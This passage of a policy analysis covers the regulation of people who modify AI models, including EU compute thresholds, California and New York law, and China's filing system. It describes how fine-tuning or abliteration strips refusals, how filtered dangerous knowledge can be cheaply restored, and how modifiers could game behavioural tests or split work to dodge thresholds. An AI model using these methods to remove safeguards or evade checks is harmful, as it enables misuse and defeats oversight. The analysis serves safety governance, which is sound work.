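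The comparison with fertiliser sales works fairly well for a fine-tuning service, where the developer deals with each customer. It works less well for spotting suspicious orders, because a bomb-maker needs a noticeable quantity of fertiliser, whereas a customer can strip a model's refusals with a handful of training examples and can disguise those examples. The comparison mostly fails for open weights, because the first approved customer can copy them for everybody else, whereas a sack of fertiliser can be used only once. To turn away people with a record of abuse, developers would also need a central register, so that someone banned by one developer couldn't go to another.

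Developers can limit how customers fine-tune their models. Williams and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, barring customers from using more than 10% of the model's original training compute, or requiring extra checks above that level. Fine-tuning usually needs so little compute that it would rarely reach this threshold, though a large round of continued pre-training, which could add real capability, might. Inspecting the fine-tuning data is more promising for changes that need little compute. A developer could look for material on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and close the account of anyone who uploads it.

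A developer can also leave a safety margin. Suppose it would refuse to release any model that scored 60 or more on a test of dangerous skill, and its experiments show that fine-tuning can add 12 points. It should treat 48 as the limit. The developer would also tell modifiers which changes the margin allows for, so that anyone who goes further knows the original safety case no longer covers the modified model. Most of these measures are still proposals or voluntary, but the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them.

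### Worst-case testing

The margin depends on how much a determined modifier could achieve, which OpenAI tried to measure before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

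The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside tests.

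Wallace and colleagues trained the model to hack using 264 puzzles from security competitions. It improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but chance could explain the gain, and without hints it solved none of the exercises set in simulated computer networks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses that training on hacking didn't fix, such as giving up too early or managing its time badly.

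OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

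This is the best example of the original developer as least-cost avoider. Few modifiers could have afforded the experiment, and none of them has to repeat it to learn roughly what happens when someone removes gpt-oss's refusals. The result is only a rough upper bound, though, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolding and didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, since a long series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

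The reassuring result on hacking applies to a model from 2025. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of tasks in its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for the previous version (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot's test differs from OpenAI's, but the increase shows why a duty to run worst-case tests would have to apply to every major release.

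### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In the stronger version of the filter, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the weaker version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

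They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the leading alternatives to filtering. A modifier is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

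Filtering has gaps, however. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it, so a modifier who adds a search tool can get round some of the protection. Fine-tuning the models and also supplying such passages defeated every defence they tried. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge, not for general tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, and much of the accidental damage from fine-tuning involves such tendencies.

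Filtering training data can be cheap to reverse, even when it resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse it for less than $100 of computing. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Recovery cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. These models are specialised rather than general-purpose. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that filtering may also leave some of the ability in place. Simple statistical readings of the internal activity of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on filtered data, predicted viral virulence about as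 well as a model trained without filtering did.

The data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that one research collection of biological-threat text and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. But once someone has assembled such a dataset, either the dataset or the finished model can circulate, and nobody else has to pay to make another.

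Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then, once every 50 steps, used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text less well. At about a billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone (2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million), and the advantage grew with the size of the model. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is roughly the text of twenty books. These figures differ from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two papers measured recovery differently, so the gap doesn't show that one method is weaker than the other.

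Moonshot said it had filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this filtering. Constantin also reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7%. A malicious modifier could start from that model instead. Filtering would therefore do much more good if all the leading open-weight developers had a duty to do it than if one careful company did it alone.

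### Costs for small firms

The main economic objection to regulating modifiers is that it would drive out the small ones. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which is harder for a start-up to afford than for Microsoft, and fine-tuning is so cheap that even a modest filing or test could cost more than the modification. Williams and colleagues expect that some firms would leave the market or never enter it, and that others would not comply if they thought the regulator was unlikely to notice. Losing small modifiers would also make the market more concentrated.

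This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Williams and colleagues do not estimate what any of the six duties would cost a small firm, and they leave the economic effects to later research. The total would depend heavily on the duty. In the illustrative example, if each test cost $1,000, preventing one risky modification would cost about $89,000. That would be well worth paying to reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic, but not to prevent a shopping assistant from becoming slightly ruder.

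The usual reply is that duties can be scaled to the modification. A modifier could add a page to the developer's documentation instead of writing its own, or show that the modified model stays within the original safety case instead of producing a new one. This would also require less expert work, which matters because there may not be enough specialists to write thousands of good safety cases, or enough regulators to read them.

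Scaling duties to the size of the firm is riskier, because one person can strip the safeguards from a powerful model and distribute it to millions. Regulating only original developers can still burden small firms. If a developer responds by closing its fine-tuning service to customers it can't cheaply vet, a start-up avoids compliance work but loses the model it was building on.

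## Which modifications should trigger duties

Duties that scale with the modification need a trigger, a condition that determines which modifications count. The EU's existing trigger for general-purpose models depends mainly on how much compute the modifier used. Compute is fairly easy to check, but it is a poor predictor of whether the modified model will still refuse to help someone carry out a poisoning.

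### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act does not specify how large a change makes a modifier the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP.

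If a modifier cannot know or estimate *C*, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original is a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22, because the Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at roughly 10^23.

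The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model enough that regulators, and companies building on it, may need to know. Such a modification will probably also have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The Commission thinks the original developer of a model with systemic risk could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect that risk. It made the threshold relative to treat modifiers of large and small models alike, since training on the same amount of data takes more compute in a larger model.

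The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describe it as primarily forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Those who do must document only their own change, but if the original model had systemic risk, they also take on the heavier duties for such models.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, while assessing each case individually. It is therefore somewhat unclear how small modifications with large effects will be treated. Removing the refusals from one of the most capable models may well change its systemic risk significantly, even if it takes little compute. The FAQ, however, treats one third of the original training compute as the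 dividing line, which suggests that such a modification would not trigger duties.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the European Commission may consider who controls the weights. That is usually the developer, so the change could count as the developer's work and fall under its existing duties.

The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

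### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the threshold

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

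Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute was 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or 6.3×10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.1×10^24 FLOP. If a company fine-tunes every weight on 10 million tokens of its own documents, it uses 6 × (7×10^10) × 10^7, or 4.2×10^18 FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the developer's total, to become a provider.

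The difference in cost is just as large. In one worked example, the Commission assumes a chip that can perform 9.89×10^14 operations a second but runs at half that speed in practice. On such chips, the company's fine-tuning would take about 2.4 chip-hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $5 and reaching the threshold about $2.4 million.

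A modification can change a model greatly with very little compute. On the same assumptions, the agent that sharply raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score in PostTrainBench had about 1.8×10^19 FLOP available. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold for this model is about 16,000 times that amount.

Removing refusals by abliteration takes even less compute. Running 500 short prompts through a 27-billion-parameter model to locate the refusal pattern takes about 3×10^15 FLOP. Arguably none of this counts as training compute, because the method involves no training.

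The Commission's main test uses compute to decide who takes on a provider's duties. Several of those duties concern documentation and copyright, and it makes some sense to reserve them for people who have used a lot of data. But the test also covers systemic risk, and compute is a bad proxy for whether a modifier has damaged a model's safeguards.

The argument for a relative threshold is also weaker than it seems, because such a threshold treats large and small models equally only if their developers trained them on the same amount of data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its modifier would become a provider after training it on about 1.1 trillion more. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its modifier would need 12 trillion. Models trained on more data may be harder to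 change, but the guidelines offer no evidence that they are anywhere near eleven times harder. As developers use more training data, the same modification becomes less likely to make the modifier a provider.

### Modifications that take a model past 10^25

A model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP is below the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If another company adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP through continued pre-training, the total rises to 1.05×10^25, which is above the threshold. But the company has added only 31% of the original compute, so it does not meet the one-third criterion.

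An earlier draft from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have covered this company. Under that draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* from April 2025, a modifier who took a model without systemic risk past 10^25 FLOP in total would have had the duties for a model with systemic risk. This applied only if the modifier knew the original compute or could reasonably have been expected to know it. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risk. The original developer had no duty to do so because its model was below the threshold.

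The July guidelines have no such rule for modifiers. Their section on systemic risk covers only people who modify a model that the European Commission already classes as having systemic risk. Some other modified models should still be covered, because when a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train them towards the new model's total. If the company in the example had added 2.8×10^24 FLOP, it would have become a provider under the one-third criterion, and its model's total would have been 1.08×10^25 FLOP. The Act's ordinary presumption of systemic risk should then apply. But with 2.5×10^24 FLOP added, the model's total is still over the threshold for that presumption, and the guidelines don't clearly make anybody responsible for assessing it.

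The draft's other thresholds were also much lower, fixed at about 3×10^21 FLOP for ordinary duties and 3×10^24 FLOP for modifying a model that already had systemic risk. The company with the 70-billion-parameter model would have crossed the lower threshold after training on about 7 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the final text. That seems low enough to cover quite a few serious continued pre-training projects, but not the typical business fine-tune.

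### A real modification above the line

When the AI Office wrote the draft, it assumed that no existing modification significantly changed systemic risk, but that assumption did not hold for long. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2, a model that users noticed was built on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed this and said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training.

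If a quarter of the total compute came from the base model and three quarters from Cursor, the modification used about three times the original compute, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

Cursor's work may also have taken the model past 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so *P* in the formula is 32 billion. Moonshot trained its predecessor on about 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued training on roughly 15 trillion more, which gives about 5.9×10^24 FLOP for the base. If that was "about a quarter" of the total, as Robinson says, Cursor's work took about 1.8×10^25 and the total was about 2.3×10^25. These are all rough figures. A provider whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*.

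Cursor could argue that it is not the provider of a new general-purpose model because Composer 2 is a specialised coding model. The guidelines exempt models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, but this is harder to argue for a model built from a general one like Kimi. Cursor could also dispute which operations count towards the threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights, and in reinforcement learning some of the compute goes into generating answers for the grader to score. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of its compute went directly into changing the weights, which is unlikely.

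In practice, the criterion can identify a company that has done enough training to resemble an original developer, which is probably its best use.

### Errors and loopholes

Compute is more predictable than most alternatives because a modifier can calculate it before starting. But the result can still vary widely, because the European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. If a modifier underestimates its own compute by 30% and overestimates the original model's by 30%, the ratio it reports will be only 54% of the true one (0.7/1.3). A modification that used 60% of the original compute would then appear to have used 32%, just below the one-third threshold. With the opposite errors, a modification that used 20% could appear to exceed the threshold.

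Not knowing *C* also makes the threshold stricter. A modifier who knows that the original model took 8×10^24 FLOP to train has a threshold of about 2.7×10^24. One who can't find out or estimate the figure must use the fallback of 3.3×10^22, which is about 80 times lower. This usefully gives modifiers a reason to ask developers for the number, but a developer could subject a competitor to the stricter threshold by keeping it secret. Modifiers of open-weight models are less exposed to this, since developers often publish the model's size and number of training tokens, which can be used to estimate *C*.

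Companies might avoid the threshold by splitting up the work. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last model has nearly 2.9 times the compute of the first (1.3^4), yet none of the four has passed the one-third threshold. The guidelines don't explain how to treat such a chain. One company could do the same with four subsidiaries, although the Commission might treat them as one modifier.

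Distillation is another possible loophole. A modifier can train a model on the outputs of a much stronger one without counting the compute that went into training the stronger model. For models with systemic risk, the modifier must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public. Someone near the compute threshold could therefore lower their official total by publishing the dataset, which would at least let outsiders inspect it.

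### Measuring changes in behaviour

A more direct approach is to compare how the original and modified models behave. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, proposed ways to measure behavioural change and so decide when a modified model counts as a new one. It also proposed proxies for when measurement is impractical.

The simplest way to compare a modified model with the original is to ask both the same questions and subtract one score from the other. This can miss many changed answers. Suppose the original answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the modified model gets 100 of those wrong but correctly answers 100 that the original missed. Both models score 700, though one answer in five has changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A regulator would do better to look at both the difference in scores and the share of answers that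 changed in this way.

A finer measure compares the probabilities that the models give to each possible next word. For a given prompt *x*, let *p*(*w*) be the original's probability for word *w* and *q*(*w*) the modified model's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

*K*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)]

summed over all possible words. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The regulator could average it over many prompts. Someone who has both sets of weights can calculate this easily, but a customer of a fine-tuning service may not be able to see the probabilities.

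Such measures would detect the change in PostTrainBench that measuring compute misses. But a model can change a great deal without becoming more dangerous, as when a company teaches it to answer in Basque and alters nearly every word it produces. Removing a model's refusals, on the other hand, may leave its answers to ordinary questions almost unchanged. A trigger based on risk therefore has to use prompts that test for risk, and has to count a fall in refusals differently from a rise.

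The right prompts are hard to choose in advance. For example, the standard questions missed the misalignment in the models fine-tuned on poisoned fish recipes. A modifier could also train the model on the published test prompts until it passed, or train several versions with different random seeds and submit the one with the best score. Both would be harder if a regulator or a model host ran the tests with secret prompts.

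In the draft guidelines, the AI Office considered benchmarks for a related question, whether a model is general-purpose. It judged them too immature to be a reliable criterion and preferred one that small companies could easily check. This is a reasonable concern, since a modifier wants to know whether a duty applies before paying for the training, and a behavioural test can be run only afterwards. For systemic risk, however, lawmakers wanted compute thresholds to be supplemented with benchmarks and other indicators of capability, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* sets out.

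A regulator could avoid some of the cost by using a proxy, such as compute, the number of training examples, how much the weights changed, or the subject of the data. The first three share a weakness, since a handful of harmful examples can do more damage than a large clean dataset. The subject of the data is more informative, but it would not reveal the risk from data that looks harmless, such as booking messages.

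### Compute combined with consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which would check whether a modification has introduced or worsened a risk. The method comes from Doteveryone, a former British think tank. A team meets before release to ask what consequences the product might have, intended or not, which are worth promoting, and which it should prevent.

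In Hacker and Holweg's scenario of the outdated factory manuals, the modification uses no training compute, but half an hour spent asking what would happen if the manual were wrong might reveal the danger to workers. A scan can consider where people will use the model, which neither FLOP nor a general benchmark can measure, and it takes a small firm an afternoon.

The test's reach depends on how its two parts are combined. If a modification had to exceed the compute threshold and also look risky in the scan, the test would cover even fewer modifiers than the Commission's does, and it would miss abliteration. If either was enough, the test would catch more, but everyone below the threshold would have to run a scan to learn whether they had any duties. Making either sufficient seems much better for safety, but it would amount to a light duty on all modifiers, and a government should acknowledge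 this when it estimates the costs.

Scanning is less predictable than counting compute because two honest teams can foresee different consequences, and the team that knows least about AI safety may be the most confident that nothing will go wrong. A bank that fine-tunes a model on customer correspondence won't consider that this could weaken the model's refusals unless someone has told it. Scanning is also easy to game, because a modifier who wants to avoid duties can list only minor risks, such as spelling mistakes. A regulator could help by publishing a short list of known hazards that every scan must consider, with loss of refusals at the top.

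### Asking about safeguards

Williams and colleagues' proposed test is based more directly on risk. Two of its questions concern the modification itself: whether it has altered the model's safeguards, and whether there is some other reason to expect an unacceptable risk. The first would cover someone who posts an "uncensored" version of Qwen, and that person could hardly deny having altered the safeguards. The second could cover a security company that trains a model on software flaws without changing its refusals, or someone who adds tools that let a model act on its own.

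Whether a modification altered the model's safeguards is the most accurate of the tests for the harms that researchers have documented. But almost any fine-tuning alters safeguards slightly, so if a drop in refusals from 95% to 94% counts, the test covers a large share of fine-tunes. A regulator would have to set a minimum, such as a fall of ten percentage points on an approved set of prompts.

The question is also circular. The bank doesn't know that it has weakened the model's safeguards, so it would honestly answer no. It would have to test the model to answer correctly, but the question was meant to decide whether it had to do that testing.

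A quick screening test would mostly solve this. Suppose the bank puts 500 harmful prompts to both models. The original refuses 90% of them and the modified model 80%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. A fall of 10 points is more than four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A fall of 3 points would be within about one and a half standard errors, and the bank could not conclude much from it. A thousand short answers cost very little to generate, and software can do most of the sorting. The screen would still need some ordinary questions as well as harmful ones, to catch emergent misalignment, which can leave refusals mostly intact.

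The questions also need to account for what the original model can do. The answer to the first question, about safeguards, is yes for the small clinical assistant built on Llama, though its lost refusals mainly endanger its own users. If the original is a raw model with no safeguards, the answer is no however capable the model is, so only the second question could trigger duties. A government concerned with weapons or large cyberattacks could ask the safeguards question only about models above some level of capability, which would spare most hobbyists. That threshold wouldn't suit a government that also wanted to protect people from a bad health chatbot.

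Malicious modifiers will lie, and if their own answers are the only evidence, they can lie more easily about how a modification affects safeguards than about how much compute it used. Once the model is public, however, the effect on safeguards is much easier to check than the compute, because anyone can download the original and modified versions and compare them.

### High-risk systems under Article 25

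The AI Act already has a trigger that doesn't depend on compute, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, rather than to models. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

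Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if it remains high-risk. So does anyone who puts their own name on such a system, or who changes the purpose of one that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer could become a provider just by writing a system prompt that tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. This would leave the weights unchanged, so there would be no training compute for the Commission's criterion to measure.

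The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose systems have an obvious incentive to include that restriction in their terms, which would leave the employer with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them.

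The exception for planned changes is more useful. A provider that expects a hospital to retrain its system every year can assess that retraining in advance, and the hospital can then do it without becoming a provider. Developers of general-purpose models could similarly publish a list of modifications they had tested. But a provider could plan for "any further training" and so exempt almost every change.

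None of this has been tried in practice yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems covered because of their use, such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for those in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Office is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026). Even when the duties apply, they won't cover someone who strips the safeguards from a general chatbot and posts it online without intending a high-risk use.

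### Compute thresholds in the United States

American states also use compute thresholds, but they apply them to the model's total compute rather than to the compute used for the modification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

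SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it isn't obvious whether a modifier must also count the computation used by the original developer. Suppose a company uses 4×10^25 operations to modify a model that took its original developer 1.5×10^26. The total is 1.9×10^26, well above the threshold. However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that the company must use more than 10^26 operations itself. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a student who fine-tuned the same model for an hour would become a frontier developer. It also means that almost no modifier will be covered. The rule on fine-tuning mainly stops an original developer from lowering its own total by labeling part of the training as fine-tuning.

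New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 had no equivalent rule for fine-tuning, but it counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The governor signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California more closely, and it should now treat later fine-tuning much as SB 53 does.

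California's earlier bill, SB 1047, dealt with modifiers more directly. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for the modified version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were equally dangerous.

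Here is how the compute tests would probably treat five modifications. "Yes" means the modifier would take on a developer's or provider's duties, assuming they know the original compute and the model is on the relevant market.

| Modification | EU draft (April 2025) | EU guidelines (July 2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2×10^18 added to a model of 6.3×10^24 | No | No | No | No |
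| 2.5×10^24 added to a model of 8×10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
| About 1.8×10^25 added to a model of 5.9×10^24 (Composer 2, estimated) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4×10^25 added to a model of 1.5×10^26 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Refusals removed from a model of 1.5×10^26, with almost no training | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The EU guidelines cover Cursor but not the company in the fourth row, which used more than twice as much compute, because that company started from a much larger model. This is hard to justify if the aim is to find the most capable modified models. SB 1047's fixed threshold handles that case better but excludes Cursor because its starting model was too small.

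The modifier in the last row has taken a very capable model and removed the refusals that guarded against misuse. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to catch this change would also catch nearly every business that fine-tunes a chatbot. Regulators could distinguish this modifier from those businesses by asking Williams and colleagues' question about altered safeguards, at least for models they can download and test.

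## Registration and documentation

The lightest duties on Williams and colleagues' list require modifiers only to provide information. Modifiers register by telling an authority that a modified model exists, and they document the model by recording what changed and giving that record to people who build on the model. Neither step alters the model, so any benefit depends on somebody reading the information and acting on it.

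### What a modifier would file

Williams and colleagues propose that the few modifiers covered by their test should tell an authority which model they modified, what they changed and what they intend to do with the result. Only people who modify an already regulated model would have to file this information. A government could also exempt them if the original developer had shown that the model posed no unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

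When a modifier should register is less settled. One option is to require registration when a modifier plans to change a model above a certain amount of training compute. That would give the authority time to intervene, but it would also cover projects that fail or never start. The main test depends on what the modification did, so a modifier could apply it only afterwards. Registering after training but before release looks like the best compromise, because the modifier then knows what the model is like and nobody else has a copy. Medicines regulators in the EU and UK vary the timing with the risk. A manufacturer can make a minor change to an approved drug and notify them, but needs their approval before selling a drug with a major change.

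An authority could use these filings to learn who modifies models and why, to pick out suspicious cases, and to warn everyone who had built on a model with a serious fault. It could not read every filing closely if the duty covered all modifiers. People post roughly 70,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in a year, and spending an hour on the filing for each would alone occupy some 40 full-time officials.

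### A library of original models

Hacker and Holweg propose two voluntary databases. In the first, developers would deposit a reference copy of each original model. If a modified model later caused harm, an investigator could test both versions on the same inputs. In one of their scenarios, a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance discriminates against some customers. If the original model also discriminates, the fault lies with its developer; otherwise, the modifier's data is the likely cause.

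A reference copy would take up gigabytes or terabytes, which Hacker and Holweg consider manageable. They think the training data, however, would be too large and sensitive to upload. To encourage deposits, they suggest a new law under which a court would presume that the original model was at fault if its developer had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut this presumption with documents or by showing evidence in confidence to a neutral third party.

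Modifiers would use the second database to record the core features of their own models. Hacker and Holweg hope it would encourage modifiers to share safety information, but those who volunteered would probably be the ones who already kept good records.

The library of originals seems more useful, particularly for closed models. A developer can withdraw or replace a model that it offers only through its own service, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. But a library holding the weights of the most capable closed models would attract thieves, so their developers would have good reason to stay out. The presumption would push them towards the confidential route instead.

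### Notification in the EU

The EU already has a notification duty, but it covers very few modifiers. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, one of the compute triggers for presumed systemic risk. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends.

The notification has to state the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider can also argue that the model does not present systemic risk, for instance by submitting test scores that put it well behind the most advanced models. The European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with good safeguards still presents a risk that someone has to manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers these arguments.

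The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and it can add a model that nobody has notified it of. The Commission learns from this which companies to supervise, but a notification contains little about a modification beyond its size. Someone who only removed a listed model's refusals would probably have nothing to notify the Commission of.

The Act's other register, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is an EU database that covers high-risk systems rather than models. An employer that modified recruitment software and so became its provider would have to register itself and the software there. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, the database will contain little information about modifiers for some time.

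### Filing and registration in China

China's rules provide two procedures for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. One is a national filing, and the other is a lighter registration with a local office of the internet regulator, for applications that call a model someone has already filed. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, a live product must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

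A company that changes a filed model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, probably cannot use the lighter registration procedure and would have to go through the national one. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide to the rules on AI-generated content, explains that registration may be available to an application that adds prompt templates to a filed model "without changing its weights". An application that adds retrieval can often register too, depending on its design and on local officials. An application that calls an overseas model not filed in China generally cannot register.

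Mercedes-Benz went through that procedure for an in-car assistant that uses the Skylark model from Douyin, a Chinese video platform. Several national authorities reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Using another company's model evidently does not guarantee the lighter treatment. A national safety standard supports both procedures and the testing of services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English.

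China's generative AI register is growing quickly. Companies completed 446 national filings and 330 local registrations in 2025, bringing the totals to 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of June 2026 the totals were 988 and 598, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*.

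These numbers are small compared with the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, mainly because the Chinese duty applies to public services rather than to models. This keeps the workload manageable, but it also means that genuine internal use generally falls outside the system, and that someone who only posts modified weights for download may not be offering a service. Influence on public opinion doesn't reliably indicate whether a model can help someone break into computers, so a government worried about dangerous capabilities would need a different criterion.

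### The four documents in the AI Act

In the EU, a modifier who becomes the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare four documents. Recital 109 of the AI Act limits each document to the modification, and providers of some open-source models are exempt from two of them.

| Document | Who can see it | What the modifier covers | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training, testing and new data sources | Yes |
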